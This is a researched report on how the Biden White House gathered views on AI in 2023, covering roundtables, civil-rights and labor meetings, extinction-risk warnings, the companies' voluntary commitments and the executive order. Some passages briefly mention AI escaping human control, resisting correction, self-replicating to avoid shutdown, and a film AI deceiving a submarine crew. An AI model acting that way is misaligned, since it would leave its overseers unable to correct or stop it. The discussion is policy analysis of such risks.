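Etzioni's own dream was technology for disabled people. He argued that AI helps people most with what they find hardest, so someone who cannot see or walk well can gain more than someone who can. Biden was noncommittal and said he would like to see a broader consensus. Etzioni then proposed making it easier for skilled AI workers and students to stay in the United States, which would require political effort but little money. He joked that Biden promised to solve the problem within 15 minutes.

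Doudna's contribution is the least certain. She may have told Biden how machine learning could speed up gene editing for medicine and the climate, which was the subject of a talk she gave that summer, summarized in *The Future of ML in Biology* (Doudna, 2023). She could also have spoken about restraint. In 2015 she was among the scientists who urged colleagues not to use gene editing to alter human embryos for pregnancy until society had discussed the risks.

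### Young people and deepfakes

Steyer told the Los Angeles Times he had warned Biden that young people could be AI's biggest winners or losers, and that AI could make mental health problems worse. He said Biden had talked about what AI might do to democracy. Bruce Reed, who later became Steyer's colleague, traveled with the president that day.

Etzioni came to the meeting as an optimist, but the discussion of fakes left him worried that a deepfake released just before an election could change the result. In January 2024 he launched TrueMedia, a nonprofit that offered a free tool for detecting fake images, video and audio. He told GeekWire that "this wasn't what I was focused on" before the meeting.

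Etzioni told the story repeatedly, and his account came to include later events. On a podcast published by the Center for Humane Technology (2024), he credited Harris with raising deepfakes, particularly a fake picture of the Pentagon on fire. He then said that in the context of the meeting he had naturally thought of a fake robocall in Biden's voice and a fake recording in Slovakia's election, both of which came months after the meeting. Harris, who was interviewing him, dated the meeting to July. In the same month as the podcast, in Madrona's *IA Summit 2024* (2024), Etzioni dated the Pentagon picture to 2021, although it had circulated in May 2023.

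None of this casts much doubt on the central point, because Etzioni had already told GeekWire in 2023 that the group discussed election misinformation. But his accounts from that year are the better source for details.

### Tristan Harris and the extinction figure

Harris described the meeting to Mary Louise Kelly of NPR two days later, in an interview that appears on KALW as *Takeaways from the roundtable with President Biden on artificial intelligence*. He said the group had talked a lot about "truth, trust and democracy", and that he had focused on this with Biden. He expected AI to supercharge the disinformation that social media already spread. His two examples were the Pentagon picture and a fake video in which Biden appeared to announce a military draft. Such fakes, he said, could move the stock market or mislead people in an already fragile world.

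Kelly then read Harris a line from a talk Harris had given in March, which said that half of AI researchers believed there was at least a 10 percent chance that humans would go extinct because they could not control AI. Kelly asked whether he shared that view. Harris didn't answer directly. He said that he did not want to alarm people but that they needed an honest assessment of the risk, and that many people inside AI companies did not know how to safely manage even what already existed.

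The figure came from a 2022 survey by AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI's long-term effects. The group contacted about 4,300 people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 738 responded. It asked a random subset how likely it was that human inability to control future advanced AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median of the 162 answers was 10 percent, so half of those people did put the chance at 10 percent or more.

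Harris's number was therefore correct, but he left out disempowerment, which could include a future in which people survive but permanently lose control of their affairs. He also attributed the views of 162 people to AI researchers in general, although only 17 percent of those contacted had taken part in the survey, and people worried about AI may have been more likely to respond.

The same survey contains another reason for caution. AI Impacts asked a different subset of respondents about extinction or disempowerment from future AI advances of any kind, and the median of their 149 answers was 5 percent. Loss of control is only one way AI could cause such a disaster, so the median for this broader question should have been at least 10 percent. The gap could be chance, since different people answered the two questions, or the mention of losing control may have made disaster easier to imagine.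 Either way, the 10 percent figure is a rough indication of opinion, not a measurement of the danger. But a 5 percent chance of human extinction or anything close to it would still be a good reason to talk to a president.

Why, then, did Harris talk to Biden about disinformation? He did not explain his choice to Kelly, so the possible reasons are all inferences.

Harris probably had only about three minutes, and the White House had presumably invited him because of the work he was best known for. He could build on what Biden already knew, since Biden saw social media as the great missed opportunity to regulate technology and had seen fakes of himself. To make a case about extinction, Harris would have had to explain how people could lose control of a computer program and then defend a disputed number.

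The other guests may also have discouraged Harris from warning about extinction. Etzioni said at the summer conference that fears of AI taking over the world assumed it had a will of its own, when it was a tool, like a power saw. Li thought it better to deal with present problems than existential ones, according to People of Color in Tech's *Fei-Fei Li Is The AI Pioneer Urging "Moonshot" Funding* (2023). Buolamwini later argued on Harris's podcast, Your Undivided Attention, that the most urgent risks were bias, discrimination and the power of technology companies. A warning could easily have started an argument that took up much of the meeting, though there is no evidence that Harris considered this.

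Another possibility is that Biden had already heard the warning. On 1 June he said that some of the scientists he had met were "very worried" about AI overtaking human thinking and planning (Musto 2023, *Biden says artificial intelligence scientists worried about tech overtaking human thinking*). Harris could have read this and decided to add something else.

Harris may not have changed the subject at all, because disinformation had been a large part of his warnings all along. He gave the March talk with Aza Raskin, a co-founder of his center, and although they used the extinction figure near the beginning, they spent most of their time on more immediate dangers such as fake media, fraud and the collapse of trust.

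He was the guest most likely to raise extinction with Biden, but by his own account he spent his time mainly on something else. Lack of time and his reputation as a critic of social media are probably enough to explain that choice, which does not show that he thought extinction unlikely. He may also have mentioned it, since "focused" does not rule out other subjects.

Harris also told Kelly that the meeting had not focused on specific regulatory proposals, which he was discussing separately with OSTP and other parts of the administration. One of his ideas was to make companies legally liable for harm that followed from releasing a large model, to give them a reason to slow down. This fits the other accounts, in which the most specific requests were for research funding and immigration reform. The ban on facial recognition is an exception, but Etzioni's story makes it sound more like a political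 curiosity than a detailed plan.

### How Biden responded

Everyone who described Biden's behavior praised it. Steyer said he was really engaged, Reich said he was very engaged and asked good questions, and Etzioni found him focused, sharp and witty. None of them repeated a question he asked. Guests who hope to be invited back have little reason to say a president seemed inattentive, and each of them had a cause that would look stronger if he had listened closely. Their agreement is decent evidence that he took part in the discussion, but we can learn little from it about what he thought.

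Li said Biden recognized her from the meeting when she ran into him after his March 2024 speech to Congress, according to WSHU's *Why one AI expert was pleased Biden addressed AI* (2024). She congratulated him on being the first president to mention AI in a State of the Union address. He smiled and said, "yes, and we have to keep it safe". Li took him to believe that AI could bring cures and new materials but could also harm people, though his words fit almost any view of the risks.

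Etzioni was the only guest to report that competition with China came up. He said that the rivalry was "top of mind" and that officials from the National Security Council and the chief of staff's office were there. His mention of the chief of staff's office could refer to Reed. The only member of the National Security Council staff in the surviving part of Gangitano's list of motorcade passengers is the director of the White House Situation Room, whose job did not center on AI. Other officials may have traveled separately.

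None of the six guests' accounts mentions biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control or job losses as a subject of the meeting, even though the White House had put job losses first when it explained the guest list. This is only moderate evidence that nobody brought these subjects up, because the guests were mostly giving short interviews about their own concerns, and their accounts together cover perhaps ten minutes of a discussion that lasted nearly an hour and a half. Doudna, who knew the most about biology, is the only guest who does not seem to have spoken publicly about the meeting.

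## How did civil-rights, labor and consumer groups reach the White House?

None of the eight experts who met Biden in San Francisco represented a trade union or one of the large civil-rights organizations. Biden told them that Vice President Kamala Harris would meet civil-rights and consumer groups the following month. These groups came to reach the White House mainly through her and the domestic policy staff.

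Union officials came first, on 3 July. The White House (2023) summary lists eleven, representing teachers, actors, screenwriters, truck drivers and others. They said some employers used AI to track how fast people worked, often inaccurately, and that this raised stress. They also feared that AI would cut jobs and threaten performers' control of their voices and likenesses. Some had seen AI make repetitive or dangerous work easier. Prabhakar attended, along with economic policy aides and one of Harris's advisers.

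### The meeting of 12 July

Nine days later Harris received ten guests in her ceremonial office, in the building next to the White House:

- Maya Wiley of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, Janet Murguía of the Latino organization UnidosUS, Lisa Rice of the National Fair Housing Alliance, and Susan Henderson of the Disability Rights Education & Defense Fund.
- Alexandra Reeve Givens of the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) and Harlan Yu of Upturn, whose groups work on technology and rights, and Mary Anne Franks of the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which campaigns against online sexual abuse.
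- Liz Shuler of the AFL-CIO, the largest federation of American unions, and Jo Ann Jenkins of AARP, which represents older Americans.
- Sneha Revanur, the founder of Encode Justice, a youth movement.

The White House summary lists three senior officials besides Harris: Prabhakar, domestic policy adviser Neera Tanden, and Jen Klein of the Gender Policy Council. CyberScoop's *Civil society, labor and rights groups express concerns about AI* adds staff from the National Security Council, the National Economic Council and the Office of Management and Budget.

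According to the summary, the guests described scams aimed at older people, a biased algorithm that denied women job interviews, and automated trackers that made warehouse workers skip breaks and move dangerously fast. But the White House had already given reporters the same three examples in a background note, which *Vice Presidential Pool Reports of July 12, 2023* (Gaynor, 2023) reproduces. The note refers to "tomorrow's meeting", so officials seem to have written it the day before. The guests may well have raised all three examples, but the summary is mainly evidence of what officials wanted to publicize.

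In TheGrio's *VP Harris meets with leaders on AI and civil rights concerns* (2023), Wiley cited a study of racial bias in a health care algorithm and an Amazon hiring program that discriminated against women because it had learned mostly from men's resumes. Shuler said that government jobs had helped many Black workers into the middle class, so using AI to make government more efficient could hurt them most. Attendees told CyberScoop that they had also discussed deepfakes and software that helps decide who gets public benefits.

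The two sides agreed that they urgently needed to do more work on safeguards, in line with the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. The summary contains no deadline or specific promise. Reeve Givens told CyberScoop that the officials did not immediately respond when guests raised police use of AI.

### The argument about present harms

Reeve Givens published her remarks in *CDT CEO Joins Vice President Harris Roundtable on AI* (2023), so hers is the best-documented contribution to the meeting. She warned that the new focus on generative AI, or on the long-term risks of very capable models, could distract officials from AI's existing effects on people. She wanted them to keep working on consumer harms "even as you address other AI issues too".

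Her request was modest because she did not ask anyone to stop working on catastrophic risk. Her warning also applied to the excitement over chatbots. Prabhakar had won Biden's attention with a song and a picture of his dog, and a demonstration of a program that scores rental applications would have been much less engaging.

Reeve Givens then made three requests. She wanted a policy, based on the Blueprint, for all AI that the federal government develops, buys, uses or funds. She also wanted specific orders on discrimination and fraud, such as rules on how federal grant recipients must show that they do not discriminate. Finally, she wanted agencies to enforce existing law against companies, perhaps with a shared team of technical experts.

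Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested her claim about distraction on 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. Some participants read headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, while others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, or read nothing. The headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, but did not consistently reduce their concern about immediate harms. In one of the three experiments, these readers seemed to rate the impact of immediate harms slightly lower, but the larger experiment that followed did not find this effect.

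That is good evidence about how the public reacts to headlines, but Reeve Givens was worried about officials, whose time and legal staff are limited. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, points out that the experiments don't settle whether talk of existential risk changes what institutions fund and regulate.

In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) found the distraction argument largely unsupported in policy. Their evidence included Biden's October order, which covered bias, fraud, disinformation and lost jobs. (Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which organized the call for a pause.) But rights groups had spent months pressing the White House to include such harms, so the order may show that their campaign worked rather than that they had no reason to worry.

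### The case for dealing with both

Jan Brauner and Alan Chan, two AI researchers who had helped prepare the May statement on extinction risk, replied to the critics that August in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (2023). They argued that present and future harms share some causes, including that developers do not know how to make AI reliably do what they intend.

Their example was a program that hospitals used to find the patients who most needed extra care. Its designers used the predicted cost of each patient's care as a stand-in for need. Hospitals and insurers had spent less on Black patients, so the program underestimated how sick those patients were. This is probably the case Wiley cited to Harris. Sendhil Mullainathan, who spoke to the science council in May, co-wrote the original study. Brauner and Chan feared that a far more capable system could also pursue something its designers had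 not intended, and that it could resist correction.

They argued that the other shared cause was competition, which pushes companies to release systems before testing them properly. Independent audits would help with both kinds of harm, since an auditor can check a model for bias and for dangerous abilities. Other remedies overlap less. Correcting a hiring program's data would not stop someone from designing a pathogen, and tracking large purchases of computing power would not help a tenant whom a screening program has wrongly rejected. Brauner and Chan accepted that the two kinds of work sometimes differ.

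At least one of Harris's guests, Revanur, was concerned about both. In *AI Licensing for a Better Future*, a letter to members of Congress five days before the October order, her group Encode Justice and the Future of Life Institute rejected a "false choice" between documented harms and catastrophic threats. They proposed requiring developers of advanced AI to be licensed and having independent evaluators check for discrimination as well as loss of control. Revanur may have said some of this to Harris, but Reeve Givens's remarks mention her only in connection with discrimination.

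### The letters, and the problem of the police

After the July meeting, the groups focused on the coming executive order. In a letter to Harris dated 3 August, *Centering Equity, Safety, and Non-Discrimination in an Executive Order on AI* (2023), the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) asked the White House to address "harms that are occurring now". The letter cited at least five Black men whom police had wrongly arrested after relying on faulty facial recognition. It also said that 99 percent of Fortune 500 companies screened job applicants with AI or other automated systems, though that figure does not measure how often the systems discriminated.

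The same day, nine organizations wrote to Biden and Harris. In their *Letter to the White House on Forthcoming AI Executive Order*, they asked Biden to make the Blueprint binding on federal agencies, contractors and grant recipients. More than 60 groups, including several unions, repeated the demand in a letter of 5 September, published by the Center for American Progress (2023), a left-leaning think tank. They wanted agencies to submit plans within 90 days and carry them out within a year. Axios (2023) reported that industry groups were divided over whether the Blueprint should become binding.

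Both coalitions insisted that Biden apply the same rules to everyone, including law enforcement and the national security agencies. The ACLU supported this demand by pointing out that intelligence agencies were seeking to use AI to help decide whom to watch and even whom to kill, while the public knew almost nothing about their systems or safeguards.

Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who had helped write the Blueprint at OSTP, told Boak and O'Brien that law enforcement's use of AI, including at the borders, was one of the biggest challenges inside the government. Biden's action against biased hiring programs restrained private employers, but to meet this demand he would have had to restrain his own agencies, which could argue that they needed the tools to catch criminals or terrorists. Most American police work for cities and counties, which a president cannot simply order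 to change. The nine organizations suggested attaching the Blueprint's conditions to federal grants, but that would affect only systems that police bought with federal money.

### Harris's London speech

Harris gave the fullest public version of the groups' argument on 1 November, two days after Biden signed the order. She was in London for the British government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where extinction was one of the main concerns. *Remarks by the Vice President on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (Harris, 2023) begins with cyberattacks and AI-designed biological weapons. Harris said that people called these threats existential because they could endanger humanity's existence, and that they were profound and demanded global action.

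Then she described an older man who loses his health plan because of a faulty algorithm. "Is that not existential for him?" she asked. She asked similar questions about a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with explicit deepfakes, a young father in prison because of biased facial recognition, and democracies where people can no longer tell fact from fiction. She concluded that AI safety had to cover the "full spectrum" of risk, from threats to humanity to threats to individuals.

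The argument is a good case for defining safety broadly. A government has duties to the man without health coverage whatever it believes about extinction, and his problem already exists. Such harms can also be large. Brauner and Chan cited the Dutch tax authority, which relied on AI risk profiles when it wrongly accused families of fraud and pushed tens of thousands of them into poverty.

It is a much weaker answer to people worried about extinction. Harris moved from threats that could end humanity to threats that "feel existential" to the people they affect, which is a different sense of the word. Officials and courts can at least partly remedy the harms she described, but extinction would leave nobody to remedy it and would prevent every later generation from existing. The suffering AI has already caused doesn't show how likely extinction is, or how much a government should spend to prevent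 it.

Harris also left out loss of control, which many of the worried scientists considered the most important form of the risk. She spoke only about misuse, and said biological weapons could endanger "millions", which would be a catastrophe but not extinction. So she did change the subject to some extent, although she never said that the larger threats were unreal or could wait.

At Bletchley the next day, Harris told reporters that people should define existential threats partly by "who they may harm". Her definition, like Prabhakar's broad use of "catastrophic" at Carnegie two weeks later, means officials need another word for disasters that humanity cannot recover from.

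Senator Ed Markey and Representative Sara Jacobs, who had written to Harris the day before the speech, praised her "inclusive definition of AI safety" in a statement from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs (2023). *Kamala Harris doesn't get AI* (2023), in The Spectator, countered that "not everything is about civil rights" when the technology might kill everyone. That is a fair criticism of how Harris used the word "safety". Its other objection, that people already make wrongful arrests and spread lies without AI, is poor, because people also made biological weapons without AI.

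Harris also announced that ten foundations, including Ford and MacArthur, had committed more than $200 million for work on subjects such as democracy, workers' rights and AI transparency, according to the White House's *Vice President Harris Announces New U.S. Initiatives* (2023). Open Philanthropy was therefore not the only large donor trying to influence which AI risks got attention.

### Who met Biden himself?

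| Group | Most senior person it is known to have met about AI before the order |
|---|---|
| Algorithmic Justice League, Common Sense Media, Center for Humane Technology | Biden, 20 June |
| The ten organizations at the July meeting | Harris, 12 July |
| Other unions at the listening session | Prabhakar, 3 July |
| ACLU | Unnamed White House officials, date unknown |

The company heads had better access. Harris hosted them too, on 4 May, but Biden dropped by. Zients, Reed and Sullivan also attended, and the White House did not list any of them at the 12 July meeting. Biden was at a NATO summit in Lithuania that day, but the summit's dates had been public for months, so his staff evidently did not think he needed to attend the meeting.

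At the signing on 30 October, Biden said he had the "help of civil rights leaders here today" in protecting Americans' rights. After signing, he thanked the businesses and AI developers for "educating us". These remarks were ceremonial courtesies, but they match the record of who had briefed him in person.

The lack of a meeting with Biden probably mattered little for most of what the groups wanted. Biden already cited the Blueprint in his speeches, although it was only voluntary guidance and the groups still had to persuade him to make it binding. Buolamwini had spoken to him about facial recognition. The coalitions sent copies of their letters to Zients and Reed, who saw him constantly. Unions had other ways to reach him; he was late to the signing because he was on the phone with the president of the United Auto Workers about a new contract.

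Police and intelligence agencies were the exception, because only Biden could settle a dispute between civil-rights groups and his own security officials. The ACLU and Reeve Givens had to rely on Harris and the staff to take their case to Biden, while Sullivan could speak to him directly. Some of Sullivan's staff wanted the government to use AI more, but there is no public record of what Sullivan advised on this question.

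## Did warnings of extinction reach Biden?

By early June 2023, Biden knew that some leading AI experts feared people could lose control of the technology, and he had said so twice in eight days. He did not use the word "extinction" either time, and no one who has described meeting him that year reports using it with him.

### What Biden said he had heard

On 1 June, Biden told Air Force Academy graduates in Colorado that he had met eight leading AI scientists in the Oval Office. "Some are very worried that AI can actually overtake human thinking and planning," he said. He mentioned the meeting while discussing technologies that could change the character of war, and called AI an incredible opportunity but "a lot to deal with".

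This is the strongest piece of evidence, because Biden was reporting what people had told him in person. But it covers only the start of the case for extinction. The full case also includes the claims that an AI system more capable than people might pursue a goal people did not intend, that they might be unable to stop it, and that humanity might not survive. Biden may have heard all of this and left it out of a graduation speech. The scientists could also have been worried about something short of extinction, such as armies handing decisions to machines.

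It is unclear which meeting Biden meant. The official notes to his speech identify many of the people he referred to, but none of the scientists. One candidate is the company heads' visit of 4 May, which Fox News mentioned in its report on the speech. But only four executives came to that meeting, it was not in the Oval Office, and few people would call the head of Microsoft a leading AI scientist.

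The science council's session of 4 April is another candidate. In San Francisco, Biden recalled meeting the council "and some of America's top minds", so a few outside AI experts may have attended. But the only guests he thanked by name at the start of the April session were Prabhakar and the council's other two chairs, and that session was not in the Oval Office either.

The simplest reading is that Biden held a separate Oval Office meeting that the White House did not announce. He corrected the size of the group from 12 to eight as he spoke, which suggests he was remembering a particular occasion. But when he went over his earlier discussions of AI at the start of the San Francisco meeting, he mentioned only the council and the company heads. He also gave different numbers later, about 13 a week after the Academy speech and 10 or 12 in September. The visitor logs that the White House published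 for April and May 2023 might settle the question, because many entries give the room and the person visited.

### The press conference with Sunak

Biden said more on 8 June, at a White House news conference with the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak. When a BBC reporter asked why the two countries were not negotiating a full trade agreement, Biden brought up AI in his answer (Biden, 2023, *The President's News Conference With Prime Minister Rishi Sunak*). He said that he had convened about 13 leaders in the field, "the very architects of this", and that they were very concerned about AI "getting out of hand". He said it could help to cure cancer but could also do great damage if people did not control it.

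Biden also said some industry leaders were concerned about "whether a machine will be able to begin to think for itself" and no longer need programming. He knew this sounded like science fiction, and said some of it was close to that. He called AI potentially the most fundamental technological change in human history.

These remarks are better evidence than the Academy speech that Biden had heard specifically about loss of control. They also suggest that he had only a rough idea of how it might happen. Developers already trained language models on data instead of programming each ability by hand, so machines that did not "need to be programmed" in that sense were not new. The harder problem, which Biden did not mention, is that training can produce a system whose aims differ from those its developers wanted.

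Immediately after warning about great damage, Biden said he wanted watermarks on everything AI produced, so that people would know where it came from. A watermark could help someone identify a fake video, but it would not restrain a system that had escaped its operators' control. Biden seems to have heard a general warning about control and connected it to deepfakes, the danger he had seen for himself, though he may just have been running through several policies in a hurry.

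Biden also heard about the extinction statement that afternoon, if not earlier. Sunak, standing beside him, said the pioneers of AI had warned "last week" about the scale of the challenge. Laura Barrón-López of PBS then asked Sunak about the AI leaders' letter on the threat their technology could pose to humanity "if misused". She compared the threat with climate change, which she called "another existential threat". Sunak replied that the letter was a reminder to work urgently. Biden, who was not asked, did not comment on it.

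Near the end of the press conference, Biden described global warming as the "single most consequential threat to humanity" if countries failed to deal with it. At the Academy, he had called climate change an existential threat less than a minute before he mentioned the AI scientists. He was evidently comfortable talking about dangers to all of humanity, so a wish to avoid alarming language probably doesn't fully explain why he didn't describe AI that way. He seems to have regarded AI as enormously important and possibly very dangerous, but less of a threat to humanity than climate change.

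Sunak could also have told Biden about extinction risk in private. On 24 May he had met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. According to the UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), they discussed risks ranging from disinformation and national security to existential threats. Sunak arrived at the White House 15 days later with plans for an international summit on AI safety, and Biden publicly backed him to lead it. Sunak probably explained why he thought a summit was necessary, but neither leader has published an account of what Sunak said.

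### The company heads on 4 May

Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Sundar Pichai of Google met Vice President Harris and senior officials at the White House on 4 May. Biden joined them briefly in the Roosevelt Room. According to the Associated Press, he told them, "What you're doing has enormous potential and enormous danger." He said he hoped they could "educate us" about what was most needed to protect society.

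This was stronger language than he had used a month earlier, when a reporter asked whether AI was dangerous and he said it could be. He spoke before the discussion, so something had probably changed his mind already, perhaps the ChatGPT demonstration or the session with the science council. He may also just have wanted to tell the four executives that he expected them to be careful.

According to the White House (2023) summary, Biden's practical message was that companies had a fundamental responsibility to make sure their products were safe and secure before releasing them. The summary lists risks to safety, security, human and civil rights, privacy, jobs and democratic values. The discussion covered how open companies should be about their systems, how to evaluate whether those systems were safe and worked, and how to protect them from attackers. In *Statement by the Vice President After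 Meeting with CEOs*, Harris (2023) also warned about safety, civil rights, privacy and trust in democracy, and recalled protecting older people from online scams as California's attorney general.

Extinction does not appear in the White House summary. Its broadest phrase is "current and potential risks" to individuals, society and national security, which could include extinction. Many people worried about loss of control also wanted models tested before release, but the executives could have agreed to that policy without anyone raising loss of control as a reason.

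Twenty-six days later, Altman and Amodei signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction risk. MeriTalk reported that the statement had more than 350 signatories, including Microsoft executives, though Nadella did not sign. By then, Altman and Amodei had also met Sunak.

Altman and Amodei attended both meetings, but only the British summary mentions existential threats. They may have been more direct in London, or Sunak may have asked about the subject. The difference could also lie entirely in what each government wanted to publicize, since the British text was a joint statement with the companies, while American officials wrote theirs alone. The British summary does show that Altman and Amodei were willing to discuss existential threats with a head of government that month, though they had less opportunity with Biden, who only dropped by the American meeting.

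### What the White House told reporters

Reporters asked the White House about the warnings three times that spring. The first was on 30 March, when the Future of Life Institute's letter calling for a six-month pause was in the news. In *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre*, Jean-Pierre (2023) replied that the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights already addressed the challenges the letter raised. This was partly true, since the Blueprint calls for testing before release, but it does not specifically address the letter's warning that people could lose control of future systems more capable than themselves.

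The reporter, Peter Doocy of Fox News, then quoted a much starker warning. Fox News' *White House responds to concerns about AI development* attributes it to Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how to keep very capable AI under control. Yudkowsky expected that if anyone built such an AI under anything like current conditions, "literally everyone on Earth will die". He had not signed the open letter, because he thought a six-month pause was far too little.

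Doocy asked Jean-Pierre whether she agreed that this did not sound good. People in the room laughed, and so did she. "It sounds crazy," he said. "But is it?" She told him there was a "comprehensive process" in place, a phrase she used five times in the exchange. When he asked whether Biden was worried that AI could become self-aware, she said the administration was taking the matter very seriously but did not want to get ahead of its findings.

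Doocy delivered his questions theatrically, and Jean-Pierre may have been laughing at him more than at Yudkowsky. Still, a president's staff are less likely to brief him fully on an argument they find absurd. When Biden met his science advisers five days later, his example of the harm that powerful technology could do without safeguards was social media's effect on young people's mental health.

On 30 May, the day the extinction statement came out, a reporter asked Jean-Pierre whether Biden agreed that AI posed an extinction risk comparable to nuclear war and pandemics, according to the briefing transcript published by the American Presidency Project. She did not answer yes or no, but said that AI was one of the most powerful technologies of the time and that the country had to mitigate its risks to seize its opportunities. She then mentioned the company heads' visit.

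Jean-Pierre's answer nearly repeated what Biden had posted on Twitter four weeks earlier, after dropping by the 4 May meeting. Smithsonian Magazine's *White House Urges A.I. Leaders to Consider the Technology’s Risks* quotes the post. She also described the new statement as a letter from "Elon Musk and CEOs". Musk had signed the March letter but was not among the statement's original signatories, so she had probably confused the two. She was most likely repeating familiar language about AI and did not yet know what Biden thought of the statement.

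The next day, another reporter asked whether the National Security Council took the extinction warning seriously. John Kirby, the council's spokesman, said that the council, Jake Sullivan and "certainly the President" had taken both the promise and the challenges of AI seriously since they took office. He concluded, "So, yes, we're taking this extremely seriously" (Jean-Pierre and Kirby, 2023, *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre*).

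His "yes" is the closest the White House came to endorsing the warning, but the word "this" could refer to AI in general. Until then he had spoken only in broad terms about promise and peril, and he gave no example of a step anyone had taken because of extinction risk.

The timing is more informative. Kirby spoke on the afternoon of 31 May, Biden flew to Colorado that evening, and the next day he told the cadets about the worried scientists. He did not refer to the statement, but the statement and the questions about it may have prompted him to bring up a meeting he had not mentioned in public before.

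### Who had signed the warnings?

Comparing the signatories of the two documents with the people who advised Biden is another way to judge what he might have heard. The table includes the company heads, the San Francisco guests, and the nine members of PCAST's working group on generative AI.

| Group | Members | Known to have signed the March letter | Known to have signed the extinction statement |
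|---|---|---|---|
| Company heads, 4 May | 4 | 0 | 2 (Altman, Amodei) |
| PCAST working group | 9 | 0 | 1 (Eric Horvitz) |
| San Francisco guests, 20 June | 8 | 1 (Tristan Harris) | 0 |

So at least four of these 21 people, including at least one in each group, had signed one of the warnings or were about to. The number could be higher, because both organizers kept adding names after publication. The letter's early list was also unreliable, since it included a false signature in Altman's name, which the Future of Life Institute removed.

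Biden therefore had several chances to hear about extinction from someone who took it seriously. But these counts are weak evidence of what anyone told him. Altman and Amodei met him before the statement existed, and Horvitz signed it almost two months after the council's April session. It is also much easier to sign a sentence along with hundreds of colleagues than to use a few minutes with a president on a subject that might make you sound eccentric.

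Altman, for example, did not mention extinction when he testified to a Senate subcommittee on 16 May, two weeks before he signed. Senator Richard Blumenthal reminded him that he had once called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Blumenthal suggested that he might have been thinking of jobs, and asked what his biggest nightmare was. Altman talked about jobs. He said that the industry could "cause significant harm to the world", the answer that the Los Angeles Times quoted, only after another witness, the psychologist Gary Marcus, pointed out that Altman had not named his worst fear. Demis Hassabis also seems not to have mentioned extinction when he spoke to the science council three days later.

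A signature on the March letter is even harder to interpret, because the letter also raised propaganda and the automation of jobs. Harris could have signed it mainly because of those dangers, and he said he focused on trust and democracy when he met Biden.

The absence of a signature also proves little, because someone who thought extinction unlikely might still have told Biden about it, if only to explain why he should not worry. In September, Biden mentioned "vast differences" among experts, which would be a natural way to describe hearing some people warn of catastrophe and others dismiss the idea.

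### The Mission: Impossible story

The most popular story about how Biden came to fear rogue AI involves the film *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One*. Boak and O'Brien reported, on the day Biden signed the October order, that he had watched it with Bruce Reed one weekend at Camp David, the presidential retreat. The film's villain is the Entity, an AI that has escaped its makers' control and causes the loss of a submarine and its crew in the opening minutes. Reed said that if Biden had not already been concerned about what could go wrong with AI, he "saw plenty more to worry about" in the film.

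Reed did not report anything Biden said about the film, or connect it with any decision or any part of the order. Many headlines still took his remark to mean that the film had pushed Biden to act on AI. The remark sounds like an aide's joke about a weekend off, made in an interview meant to promote the order.

The film also came out too late to have started the policy. It opened in American cinemas on 12 July 2023. By then Biden had told the company heads that their work carried enormous danger and had spoken publicly about machines thinking for themselves. His staff had been meeting on AI two or three times a week since at least June. The companies announced their voluntary commitments nine days after the film opened, so they must have done most of the negotiating before then.

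A film can affect policy, though. In June 1983 Ronald Reagan, also at Camp David, watched *WarGames*, in which a teenager hacks into a military computer and nearly starts a nuclear war. According to the journalist Fred Kaplan's book *Dark Territory*, Reagan asked the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff the following week whether something like that could really happen. The general looked into it and reported that the problem was much worse than Reagan thought. Fifteen months later Reagan signed a directive on the security of government computers.

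People who were there remembered Reagan's question, the investigation that followed and its result. No similar question from Biden has come to light. If he had asked Sullivan or Prabhakar whether an AI could really behave like the Entity, that would be strong evidence that he had thought about loss of control, and his aides would have had a good reason to tell reporters.

The film may even have strengthened his other concerns. The Entity sinks the submarine by deceiving its crew into seeing an enemy vessel that isn't there. Later it imitates a hero's voice over the radio to send Cruise's character the wrong way. Biden was already worried about cloned voices, so the film could easily have made him think of phone scams.

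## What did the briefings produce?

The White House's work on AI in 2023 mainly produced voluntary commitments from 15 companies and the October executive order. Both cover bias, deception and weapons. Each also briefly mentions AI that people might be unable to control, but neither mentions extinction.

### The voluntary commitments

On 21 July, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight promises, summarized in the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). The companies agreed to test their models before release, partly with outside experts, and to share information about risks with one another and with governments. They also agreed to guard the weights of unreleased models and reward outsiders who found flaws. They promised to help people recognize AI-generated sound and images, report on their models'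 abilities and limits, study risks such as bias, and build AI to help with problems like cancer and climate change.

The full text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), lists five things to test for: help with biological, chemical or radiological weapons; help with cyberattacks; the ability to use tools and control physical systems; the ability to "self-replicate"; and societal risks such as discrimination. Self-replication matters because a model that could copy itself onto other computers would be hard to shut down.

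The promises had little force. The text gives no one the job of checking whether companies keep them and includes no penalty for breaking them. The promises about particular models applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market, not to the chatbots people were already using. Still, Tim Fist (2023) of CNAS, a defense think tank, pointed out that the seven companies that made the promises included most of those with the expertise and supercomputers to build the most advanced systems.

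On deepfakes, Biden had asked on 8 June for watermarks on everything. The companies agreed to mark only sound and images made by new models, not text.

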